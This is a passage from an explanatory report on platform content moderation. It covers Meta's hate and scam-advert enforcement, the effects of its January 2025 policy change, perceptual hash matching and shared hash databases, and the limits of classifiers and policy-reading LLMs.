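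Companies have practical reasons to go further than the law. Even when spam and abuse are legal, they can drive away users and advertisers. A single company rule is also easier to apply. A moderator anywhere can decide in seconds whether a post compares an ethnic group to insects, but deciding whether the post is illegal may require knowing the laws of dozens of countries. The law also leaves companies largely free to set stricter rules.

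### From a published rule to a label

Meta's rule on hate shows how much work it takes to turn a public statement into a decision that software can make. The shortest version, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, is "We do not allow hateful conduct on Facebook, Instagram, or Threads." The published policy, which Meta revised in January 2025, defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic. These include race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. The policy also lists kinds of attack, such as dehumanising comparisons, slurs and calls for exclusion.

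Moderators need narrower definitions than this. In 2017 Angwin and Grassegger, writing for the news organisation ProPublica, published Facebook training slides on how to treat groups defined by two characteristics. Facebook protected "white men" because race and sex were both on its list of protected characteristics, but not "black children", because age was not on the list. The result was absurd, but it followed from a rule that thousands of moderators could apply consistently. Facebook has since given age and occupation some protection when a post mentions them together with a protected characteristic.

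The next step is to turn the definition into labels, which people apply to example posts. The labelled posts can be used to train a classifier, or to test an LLM that is given the rule as an instruction. Meta does not publish its internal labels, so the ones below are illustrative and use an invented nationality.

| Post | Target | Attack | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruritanians are cockroaches" | People, by nationality | Dehumanising comparison | Assertion | Remove |
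| "The Ruritanian government is a cockroach" | Institution | Dehumanising comparison | Assertion | Leave up |
| "My landlord is a cockroach" | One person, no protected characteristic | Dehumanising comparison | Assertion | Leave up under this rule; check the harassment rule |
| "He called us Ruritanians cockroaches. Shame on him" | People, by nationality | Dehumanising comparison | Condemnation | Leave up |
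| "Too many cockroaches at the Ruritanian market" | Unclear | Possible comparison | Unclear | Send to a reviewer |

Recording the target, attack and purpose separately takes longer than marking each post "hateful" or "not hateful", but it makes policy changes easier to apply. In January 2025, for example, Meta began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. A company with separate labels can make that change by altering the result for one combination. If it had used a single label, models trained on the old data would keep applying the old rule until someone relabelled the data.

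Examples settle cases that definitions leave open, and the most useful ones come in pairs that differ in one respect, like the first and fourth posts in the table. Examples can also show what a policy means more clearly than its public wording does. Training material that Biddle (2025) obtained for The Intercept, a news site, listed sentences that moderators should allow under the new rule, including one that called trans people immoral.

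Exceptions, such as allowing users to quote hateful speech to condemn it, are hard for software to apply because the offending words are the same. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reported that Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that Jewish users had had posts removed when they spoke out against antisemitism.

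The last step is to set enforcement priorities. The company decides whether software searches for violations or only checks content that users report, what confidence threshold it applies, and which cases reviewers see first. Two platforms could publish the same rule and remove very different amounts of content under it. An auditor therefore needs to see the priorities as well as the published rule.

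A precise definition can also miss the content it was written to catch. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters reports from late 2025 on internal Meta documents. After police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23 percent broke the company's policies. The other 77 percent, in the words of a Meta presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included promotions for fake concert tickets and job adverts from entities posing as major tech companies. Staff also noticed that the policies would not flag an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister and had run $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam adverts. Meta says it removed those adverts for other reasons.

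### Commercial goals and what theory predicts

A company's commercial goals can affect each of these steps, but mostly they affect thresholds and priorities, which outsiders cannot see.

| Goal | How it can change the system |
|---|---|
| Keeping advertisers | Bans or demotes lawful material that brands avoid; checks separately whether adverts may run beside a post |
| Keeping users | Removes spam and abuse early, but sets a higher threshold where wrongful removals would drive people away |
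| Earning from adverts | Gives paying customers more warnings, milder penalties or an extra review |
| Reducing review costs | Automates decisions, searches for fewer kinds of violation or waits for reports |
| Good relations with governments | Puts more effort into countries or topics that officials care about, or loosens a rule they dislike |

These goals often conflict. A post that annoys advertisers may keep users reading, and careful review protects users but costs money.

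Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model how a single profit-seeking platform would weigh the commercial effects of removing posts. In the model, users differ in how extreme their views are. They benefit from both reading and posting, but extreme posts put moderate readers off. If the platform deletes the most extreme posts, it loses some of the users who wrote them and gains moderate readers. Advertising income depends on the number of users, while subscription income also depends on how much each user is willing to pay.

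In the model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but it deletes less when it does. To illustrate the second difference with made-up numbers, suppose a platform has 100 users with no moderation, 115 if it deletes the worst posts, and 105 if it deletes many more. If advertisers pay $5 per user, light moderation earns the most, at $575. Now suppose the platform charges a fee instead, and users would pay $4, $5 and $6 for the three versions. Heavy moderation then earns the most, at $630, because the higher price users will pay for a more pleasant site makes up for having fewer of them.

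The paper also finds that a subscription platform always gains from a more accurate filter, while an advertising platform may not. This is probably because a poor filter lets some extreme users stay, and they see adverts like everyone else. If so, market pressure alone may not make the largest platforms improve their classifiers.

Advertisers in this model care about the size of the audience. Madio and Quinn, in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, add the risk that appearing near unsafe content will harm a brand's reputation. They find that a platform tends to moderate less than is best for society when advertisers and users have similar attitudes to such content, and more than is best when their attitudes conflict.

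There is some evidence that advertisers react to what appears on a platform. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published research on hate speech there. X claimed the group had cost it "tens of millions of dollars" by causing leading advertisers to leave, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026). A court dismissed the case in March 2024. X had a reason to put the figure high because it was seeking damages, but it is unlikely to have sued if advertisers were indifferent.

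### Scam adverts at Meta

Both models assume that users post harmful material for free and that it costs the platform money when it drives people away. Scammers, however, pay the platform to run their adverts. The documents that Reuters described are unusually direct evidence of how Meta handled the conflict between removing these adverts and earning money from them. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year.

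Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those it was at least 95 percent sure about. It charged other suspected fraudsters more to win its advertising auctions, which it called "penalty bids". If 1,000 advertisers each had a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them. About 900 fraudsters could then keep advertising, and about 100 honest businesses would avoid a wrongful ban. If a ban were the only option, the cost formula in the previous section would justify a 95 percent threshold only if banning an honest advertiser cost the company 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one.

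The threshold is consistent with a commercial motive but does not prove one. A company could choose it to protect small businesses from wrongful bans, and Meta says that in tests the penalty bids reduced scam reports and, slightly, advertising revenue. The number of warnings does not prove a commercial motive either. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before a ban, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes. Large advertisers probably attract more false flags because they run more adverts, although that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

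Other documents give money as the reason outright:

- In February 2025, Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta says that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.
- In May 2025, staff found 800 advertising accounts from China that had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the adverts. Meta says that these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.
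- In November 2024, Meta calculated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. According to the same document, its leaders had decided to act only when regulatory action was imminent. Meta denies that this is its policy.

The last document is also relevant to Meta's relations with governments. In October 2024, executives had presented Mark Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where Meta feared regulation soon. If the documents are accurate, the threat of regulation influenced where the company enforced its rules.

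Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have removed more banned adverts than it did. Adverts for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content made up about 19 percent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers. A special team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta paused the team's work after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck", and then disbanded the team. The documents do not record exactly what Zuckerberg said. By mid-2025, the share was back up to about 16 percent. Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

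Meta's enforcement system also included an exemption for some of its Chinese partners. When software flagged an advert from one of the top agencies, the advert stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta's staff noted that this gave scammers enough time to reach a very large audience. A test of the classifier's accuracy would not reveal such an exemption, because the classifier had flagged the adverts correctly.

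Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts, but he did not give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent over 18 months. Meta later announced that it had removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. This shows that Meta removes many scam adverts, but not how many it misses. The 159 million also cannot be compared with the 15 billion a day, because that estimate counts views, and a single advert may be viewed millions of times.

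On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its initial view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. The Commission faulted both Meta's risk assessment and its response, and a final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). On revenue of $160 billion, the maximum fine would be $9.6 billion. That is well above the maximum of $1 billion in penalties that Meta expected in one of the documents, and above the $7 billion a year that it estimated it earned from higher-risk scams.

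### Earning from a match

YouTube's Content ID also makes money from violations, but with the permission of the rights holders they harm. When an upload matches a rights holder's work, the rights holder can block it, collect its advertising income, or only track its audience. Rights holders choose the income for more than 90 percent of claims, according to YouTube's copyright transparency reports, and by the end of 2024 they had received $12 billion this way.

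The arrangement suits YouTube as well. A blocked video earns nothing, whereas one that stays up keeps its viewers and can bring in advertising income, of which YouTube takes a share. This fits a commercial motive, though Content ID also reduces the risk of copyright lawsuits, and the rights holder chooses whether to block the video. A mistaken match hurts the uploader, whose lawful parody or review may earn money for someone else. Viewers notice nothing wrong, so this kind of error attracts less attention than a wrongful removal.

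The same solution would not work for scam adverts. A record label can choose a share of the income over a removal, but people who lose their savings to a scam have no say in whether the advert stays up.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened some definitions in its policy and limited proactive searches to illegal and severe violations. Both changes affect how much hateful material it removes. It also ended its US fact-checking programme and began recommending more political content. Good told the royal commission that Meta wanted people to be able to say on its platforms what they could say in Congress or on the news.

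Facebook acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79 percent. When a commissioner asked Good for a plausible explanation, he replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate." Fewer searches and narrower definitions would both reduce the number, but the total does not show how much each contributed.

Meta presents the change as a success because it makes fewer mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent. Late that year, Meta first published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram.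 By the end of June 2026, it was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

A platform that removes less will usually make fewer mistaken removals, even if its judgement has not improved. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, makes this objection, and Meta's figures give it some support. Removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell by 54 percent between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 7.4 million to 3.4 million. If precision had stayed the same, mistakes in that category would also have fallen by 54 percent. The comparison is rough, because the removals are worldwide and Meta's claim about mistakes covers the United States. Meta has not published a precision figure from before the change, which would show whether its judgement had improved. The rise in precision on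 Instagram since late 2025 suggests a real improvement there.

For users, it matters more whether they see more abuse. Meta says that the prevalence of violating content stayed largely the same in most areas, but violent content and bullying increased on Facebook in early 2025, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted. Prevalence also depends on the rules, because a statement no longer counts as a violation once Meta permits it. Prevalence can therefore stay level while hostile speech increases.

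CCDH tried to measure the effect independently in *Safety Off*, published in June 2026. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, and posted in the six months before the change and the six months after. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to classify the comments, and checked the results by hand.

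Abusive comments against lawmakers of both parties tripled and violent threats quadrupled, according to *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reported that the total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Abuse and threats therefore rose less as a share of all comments.

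| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | about 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Threats and hateful comments became roughly 70 percent more common as a share of all comments, while harassment did not become more common. The politicians still received four times as many threats, and the number of threats is what matters to the person receiving them. But the share is a better measure of weaker enforcement, because part of the rise in numbers reflects more people commenting on politics. Meta's decision to recommend more political content may have caused some of that increase in commenting.

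Ynetnews reports that the classification was about 79 percent accurate. If that applied to every comment, about 1.6 million would be misclassified, far more than the 102,000 counted as abusive. The figure is more likely the share of flagged comments that were actually abusive. Errors at that rate would inflate the counts for both periods, but they would distort the comparison only if the rate differed between them.

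A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of Meta's change from the effects of other events, such as the start of a new presidency in the same month. Threats can rise quickly for other reasons. Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, cites a later CCDH analysis in which violent threats against candidates on X increased fivefold before the November 2026 elections, years after that platform had cut its moderation. Comparing Facebook with a platform that had not changed its rules in January 2025 would have made the study much stronger.

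Other studies suggest the same but have similar limits. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, examined 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and found that antisemitic harassment had increased nearly fivefold. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a study by the Nexus Project, an antisemitism research group, in which a new Instagram account received almost nothing but antisemitic posts after watching such videos for under an hour. This is a serious fault in the recommendations, but without a test from before 2025, the study does not show that the policy change caused the fault.

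There is better evidence that user reports have not replaced the searches. Ynetnews reported that Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million in the six months after the change, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. In a separate ADL test, Instagram failed to remove 93 percent of the hateful and extremist content that researchers reported. Some of the removals that no longer happened would have been mistakes, but a system that relies on reports needs users to report content and the platform to act on those reports.

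Meta answered the CCDH study by pointing to its own data, in which "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". A spokesman told the news agency AFP that Meta could not address the report's claims because it had not received a copy before publication (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026). According to Ynetnews, however, WIRED reported that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance, and many reportedly disappeared shortly before the study came out. Meta's figure and CCDH's could both be right, because Meta's is an average over all views, which a few thousand extra threats against politicians would barely affect.

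The motive for the change is less well documented than in the case of scam adverts. Meta said it made the change because its filters made too many mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes" and cited reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025).

Many observers thought that Meta wanted to please the incoming Trump administration. Donald Trump said the change was "probably" a response to his past threats against Zuckerberg, according to SPLC's *How Meta's policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy*. The timing fits, since Meta announced the change less than two weeks before the inauguration. But Trump was guessing, and no internal document like those on scam adverts has shown that this was the reason. Cutting costs is another possible motive, because fewer searches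 produce fewer cases to review, and Meta has since moved to replace much of its human review with LLMs.

Fear of losing advertisers evidently did not stop Meta from loosening its policy. Jonathan Greenblatt, the head of the ADL, warned in 2026 that the change could hurt the company's advertising income, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Greenblatt put Meta's revenue at $200 billion, compared with about $160 billion in 2024. Some brands may have spent less than they otherwise would have, but growth elsewhere exceeded any such loss.

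## Detecting known and new material

Matching takes less computation than prediction and makes fewer mistakes, but it finds only copies of known material. Insults, scams and new abuse images have no earlier copy to compare them with, so a large platform needs both methods.

### Fingerprints that survive small changes

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. Cryptographers design these functions so that the hash reveals nothing about the file, so even a tiny change flips about half of the bits. Gorwa and colleagues point out that changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different hash. Saving a JPEG as a PNG has the same effect. Police still use cryptographic hashes because they are fast and hardly ever match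 the wrong file, but these hashes miss any copy that an app has recompressed.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar hashes. In a simplified version, a program shrinks a picture to eight blocks and measures the brightness of each, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It writes 1 for every block brighter than the median and 0 for the rest.

| Picture | Brightness of the eight blocks | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
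|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 70, 50, 170 | 11001001 | – |
| Recompressed copy | 205, 183, 66, 47, 188, 74, 58, 171 | 11001001 | 0 |
| Copy with a dark logo over the last block | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 70, 50, 30 | 11001100 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 30, 160, 190, 50, 180, 60, 170, 40 | 01101010 | 4 |

The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance. Recompression changes every brightness value slightly but doesn't flip any bits. The logo darkens only one block, but this also lowers the median enough that the sixth block is now above it, so two bits change. A platform that treats a distance of 2 or less as a match would find both copies and ignore the unrelated picture.

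Real perceptual hashes are longer and usually record broad patterns of light and dark instead of single blocks. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image collection, describes a common one called pHash. The software converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which measures how strongly each pattern is present. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each whose strength is above the median.

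Meta's PDQ works in much the same way but produces a 256-bit hash. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) announced in August 2019 that the company, then called Facebook, was making PDQ and a tool for video free for anyone to use. Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer, and discarding the hashes of pictures with too little detail, which PDQ identifies with a quality score. Some tests use a limit of 30 bits instead. This makes little difference, because most PDQ hashes have as many ones as zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits, as in the table above.

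McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested PDQ and five other perceptual hashes on a million photographs. They altered 250,000 of them and compared each with its original. The table converts their averages for PDQ into bits.

| Pair of pictures | Average number of differing bits, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Original and a copy at 30 percent JPEG quality | 2 |
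| Original and a copy enlarged by half | 6 |
| Original and a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 |
| Original and a copy with a small watermark | 26 |
| Original and a copy with 5 percent cropped from each side | 83 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 128 |

Copies with only ordinary processing are well within the limit. Watermarked copies are within it on average, but many exceed it. Cropping moves everything in the frame, so the hash changes accordingly.

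An Australian police test on real evidence had similar results. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) used 225,887 child abuse images from ten investigations. PDQ matched 99.96 percent of the copies converted to another format, but missed just over half of those with a large, opaque logo added. People who want to avoid detection can exploit such weaknesses. A platform can respond by storing hashes of several versions of each picture, though this makes searches slower and false matches more likely.

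The match limit has to be strict because a platform compares each upload with every hash on its list. Suppose the list has 500,000 hashes and the chance that two unrelated pictures match is one in 100 million. Each harmless upload then has about a 0.5 percent chance of matching something, and 10 million uploads a day would produce 50,000 false matches. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a comparison of matching methods, found that 64-bit hashes could not achieve a rate as low as one in 100 million. Even a distance limit of zero, which accepts only identical hashes, was not strict enough.

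False matches also tend to involve particular kinds of picture. *MONET* shows groups of unrelated images whose pHash fingerprints differ by a single bit, including a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Newer systems compare descriptions produced by a neural network, and the 2026 comparison found that these separated true matches from false ones much better than hashes did. However, the descriptions are harder to inspect, and existing databases consist of older kinds of hash.

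The best-known perceptual hash for child abuse images is PhotoDNA. According to the *Annual transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, 37 of the 57 companies that answered its survey were using PhotoDNA. Microsoft licenses it to organisations that qualify. The restrictions help keep it from people who might try to defeat it, but also make independent testing difficult. McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out of their experiment for this reason, although they call it the de facto standard. There is therefore much better public evidence about PDQ's errors than about PhotoDNA's.

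Meta's video tool samples 15 frames a second, describes each frame in a similar way to PDQ, and averages the descriptions over different periods. The resulting hash is 258 kilobytes, but the first kilobyte is enough to tell most videos apart, so a system can use it to narrow the search before comparing the rest. YouTube's Content ID also matches audio, so it can recognise a song even when the pictures are new.

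### Who decides what enters a shared database

The reliability of a hash list depends on the decisions about what to include. If someone adds a harmless family photograph to a shared list by mistake, every company that uses the list may block it, and some may report the uploader to the authorities. The companies cannot detect the mistake from the hash alone.

Lists of child abuse material rely on trained reviewers. NCMEC, the US clearing house, hosts several hash lists, according to *Briefly*, a guide to child-safety measures for platforms. The hashes come from hotlines and companies. At the IWF, the British charity, people grade every image and a separate team checks the grades (IWF's *All-time hash data*). The IWF also shares its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform (IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*).

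Many organisations regard agreement among three reviewers as the gold standard. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts from seven organisations, some of which use two reviewers or bring in a third only for doubtful cases. For the same study, three experts from the Dutch police reviewed 2,031 images and videos. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was 0.670 when they worked independently and 0.893 when they could see earlier votes. Some of that increase may come from useful information, such as a colleague recognising a known series of pictures, but some may come from reviewers deferring to each other, which would make three matching votes weaker evidence than they seem.

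The same problem affects the strongest evidence that these lists are accurate. In 2023, NCMEC hired the outsourcing company Concentrix to check 538,922 images and videos on its list, and two moderators reviewed each one. Concentrix (2024) confirmed that 99.99 percent met the US legal definition and found 59 exceptions. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged files, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days. The moderators knew that NCMEC had already classified every file as illegal, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the true error rate would have to be many times higher to matter much in practice. The audit covered only the contents of the list, so it did not measure how often matching software mistakes an innocent picture for one on the list.

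Terrorist material is harder to define, and the shared database for it has looser controls. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Any member with access to its database can add hashes of material it has found, using a common set of labels. Other members see the hash and the label, and each applies its own rules to anything that matches. The database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Hashes outnumber items, presumably because members use several hashing methods and add altered versions.

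The database originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mostly al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It now also covers attackers' own footage, manifestos and several kinds of behaviour. About 91 percent of the hashes have a behavioural label, and roughly three quarters of these are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts. Deciding whether a video glorifies an attack, reports it or condemns it takes more judgement than deciding whether it comes from a listed group. Members can record whether they agree with a hash, but they had done so for only about 2 percent of hashes. Almost all of this feedback was positive, though the hashes they reviewed may not have been representative. Some hashes can no longer be re-checked, because a company may have deleted the original under its privacy rules.

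Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). As more services use the database, the benefit of correct hashes and the harm from wrong ones both increase. A company can limit the harm by sending matches on the vaguer labels to a reviewer instead of blocking them automatically.

### The Christchurch video

The 2019 attack in Christchurch showed that matching works well only after someone has identified a video. Facebook had nothing to compare the live stream with. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it while it was running, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the original, it had about 4,000 views, and someone had already posted a link to a copy on another site.

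Facebook then hashed the video and began to block copies. Sonderby's 1.5 million is the number of copies that Facebook removed in the first 24 hours, including the 80 percent it blocked at upload. Accounts of the attack often give it as the number of upload attempts, but it excludes copies that Facebook never found, so the company probably blocked less than 80 percent of all attempts.

Recordings of a screen were especially hard to match because they changed the picture's framing and quality. Facebook added audio matching to catch them and shared its fingerprints of the different versions through GIFCT. Members have kept adding to the collection. GIFCT's percentages imply that the database had roughly 90,000 hashes labelled for Christchurch at the end of 2024.

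The attack also changed how companies used the database. Gorwa and colleagues note that Facebook had promised in 2016 not to remove matches automatically. People could not have checked each of the more than a million copies blocked in a day.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

Lists of banned words are easy to build and run, and anyone can see why they blocked a post, but they miss misspellings and insults made of ordinary words. In the 1990s, researchers added hand-written rules for phrases such as "you jerk", but these rules helped only with phrases the researchers had thought of.

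Machine learning replaced the hand-written rules with patterns that software finds in labelled examples. The simplest models count the words in a post and ignore their order, so they cannot tell "you are not an idiot, he is" from "he is not an idiot, you are". Later models represent each word by the company it keeps, and current ones take the whole sentence into account. The work needed to train a classifier has changed less. For a rule against dehumanising comparisons, it would go roughly like this:

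1. Define the labels, as with the posts about Ruritanians in the previous section.
2. Sample the posts. If 0.1 percent of posts break the rule, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten violations, too few to learn from. The team therefore adds posts that users have reported or that contain suspicious words. These mostly show the model violations that people already knew how to find.
3. Annotate the sample. At least two people label each post without seeing the other's answer.
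4. Measure agreement. If trained people often disagree, the definition is probably unclear, and more data will not fix it.
5. Train the model on most of the labelled posts, and keep the rest for testing.
6. Calibrate the scores, so that of all posts scoring 0.8, about 80 percent really break the rule. The team can then choose a threshold.

Raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts, each marks 100 as violations, and they agree on 70 of those. They also agree that 870 posts are fine, so they agree on 94 percent of the posts. But two people who each marked 100 posts at random would agree on 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

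κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

This is almost the same as the Dutch police reviewers' score when they worked independently. It means that each annotator rejected 30 of the 100 items the other had labelled as violations. A classifier trained on such labels cannot be expected to settle cases on which the annotators disagreed.

Calibration also depends on how common violations are. If half of the training posts break the rule, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one in that set. On a live service where one post in 1,000 breaks the rule, the same score means odds 999 times lower, or a true probability of about 0.9 percent. This assumes that violating and permitted posts otherwise look the same in both places, which they rarely do. Calibrating on a random sample from the live service is safest, even though finding enough violations takes a lot of labelling.

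### Why rare violations cause so many false alarms

Suppose users publish one billion posts, of which one million (0.1 percent) break a rule. A classifier that finds 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 999 million permitted posts would flag 900,000 posts correctly and about 5 million wrongly.

| | False positive rate of 0.5% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
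| Violations caught | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Violations missed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 4,995,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | 15% | 90% |

At the higher rate, about 17 of every 20 flagged posts are not violations. To reach 90 percent precision without catching fewer violations, the classifier must produce one-fiftieth as many false alarms, which a small improvement in the model won't achieve. Having people review all 5.9 million flagged posts would also be expensive, taking about 49,000 hours at 30 seconds a post.

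One solution is to run the classifier on posts that users have reported, where violations are more common. Suppose users report one million posts and 10 percent of them break the rule. With the same error rates, the classifier catches 90,000 violations and wrongly flags 4,500 permitted posts, a precision of 95 percent. In practice precision would be somewhat lower, because people tend to report borderline posts. Still, this is a strong argument for treating a classifier's score on a reported post differently from the same score on an unreported one.

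A platform can also run a second, more thorough check on the posts that the first one flags. If the second check also flags 90 percent of the violations among those 5.9 million posts and 5 percent of the permitted posts, 810,000 violations and about 250,000 permitted posts remain flagged. Precision rises from 15 to 76 percent, while recall falls from 90 to 81 percent. The gain is smaller if both checks make mistakes on the same posts. Since the second check processes only 0.6 percent of all posts, it can be much slower and more expensive than the first, so an LLM is well suited to this step.

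### Models that read a written policy

A trained classifier learns from labeled posts, not from the text of the policy, so teaching it a new rule requires new labels. An LLM can instead take the policy as an instruction each time it classifies a post.

OpenAI released a model designed for this, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and anyone may download, change and run it. The model takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a decision with the reasoning that led to it (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)). The operator decides what to do with the answer. The model handles only text, so images and video need other tools.

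Operators have to write the policy specifically for the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. It warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested an ideal length of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred English words. The operator can ask for just a 0 or 1, for the number of the rule that the post breaks, or for a short explanation as well. A team could give the model the rule about Ruritanians and cockroaches, and test a change of wording the same afternoon.

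OpenAI compared the model with its own internal tool, called Safety Reasoner, and with general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
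| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on a single policy, because OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would score about 47 percent. Training a model specifically to apply policies helps, since the same model scored 14 points lower without this training. The two model sizes score so similarly that the smaller one is probably the better choice for most platforms.

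F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are. It depends on how common violations are in the test set, so the score doesn't apply to a live service where they are more or less common. If a third of the test posts broke the rule and the model had 83 percent precision and recall, its false positive rate would be about 8.5 percent. On the billion posts in the earlier example, its precision would then be about 1 percent. Scores like these are good enough for a second check or for sorting a review queue, but not for automatic removal across a whole platform.

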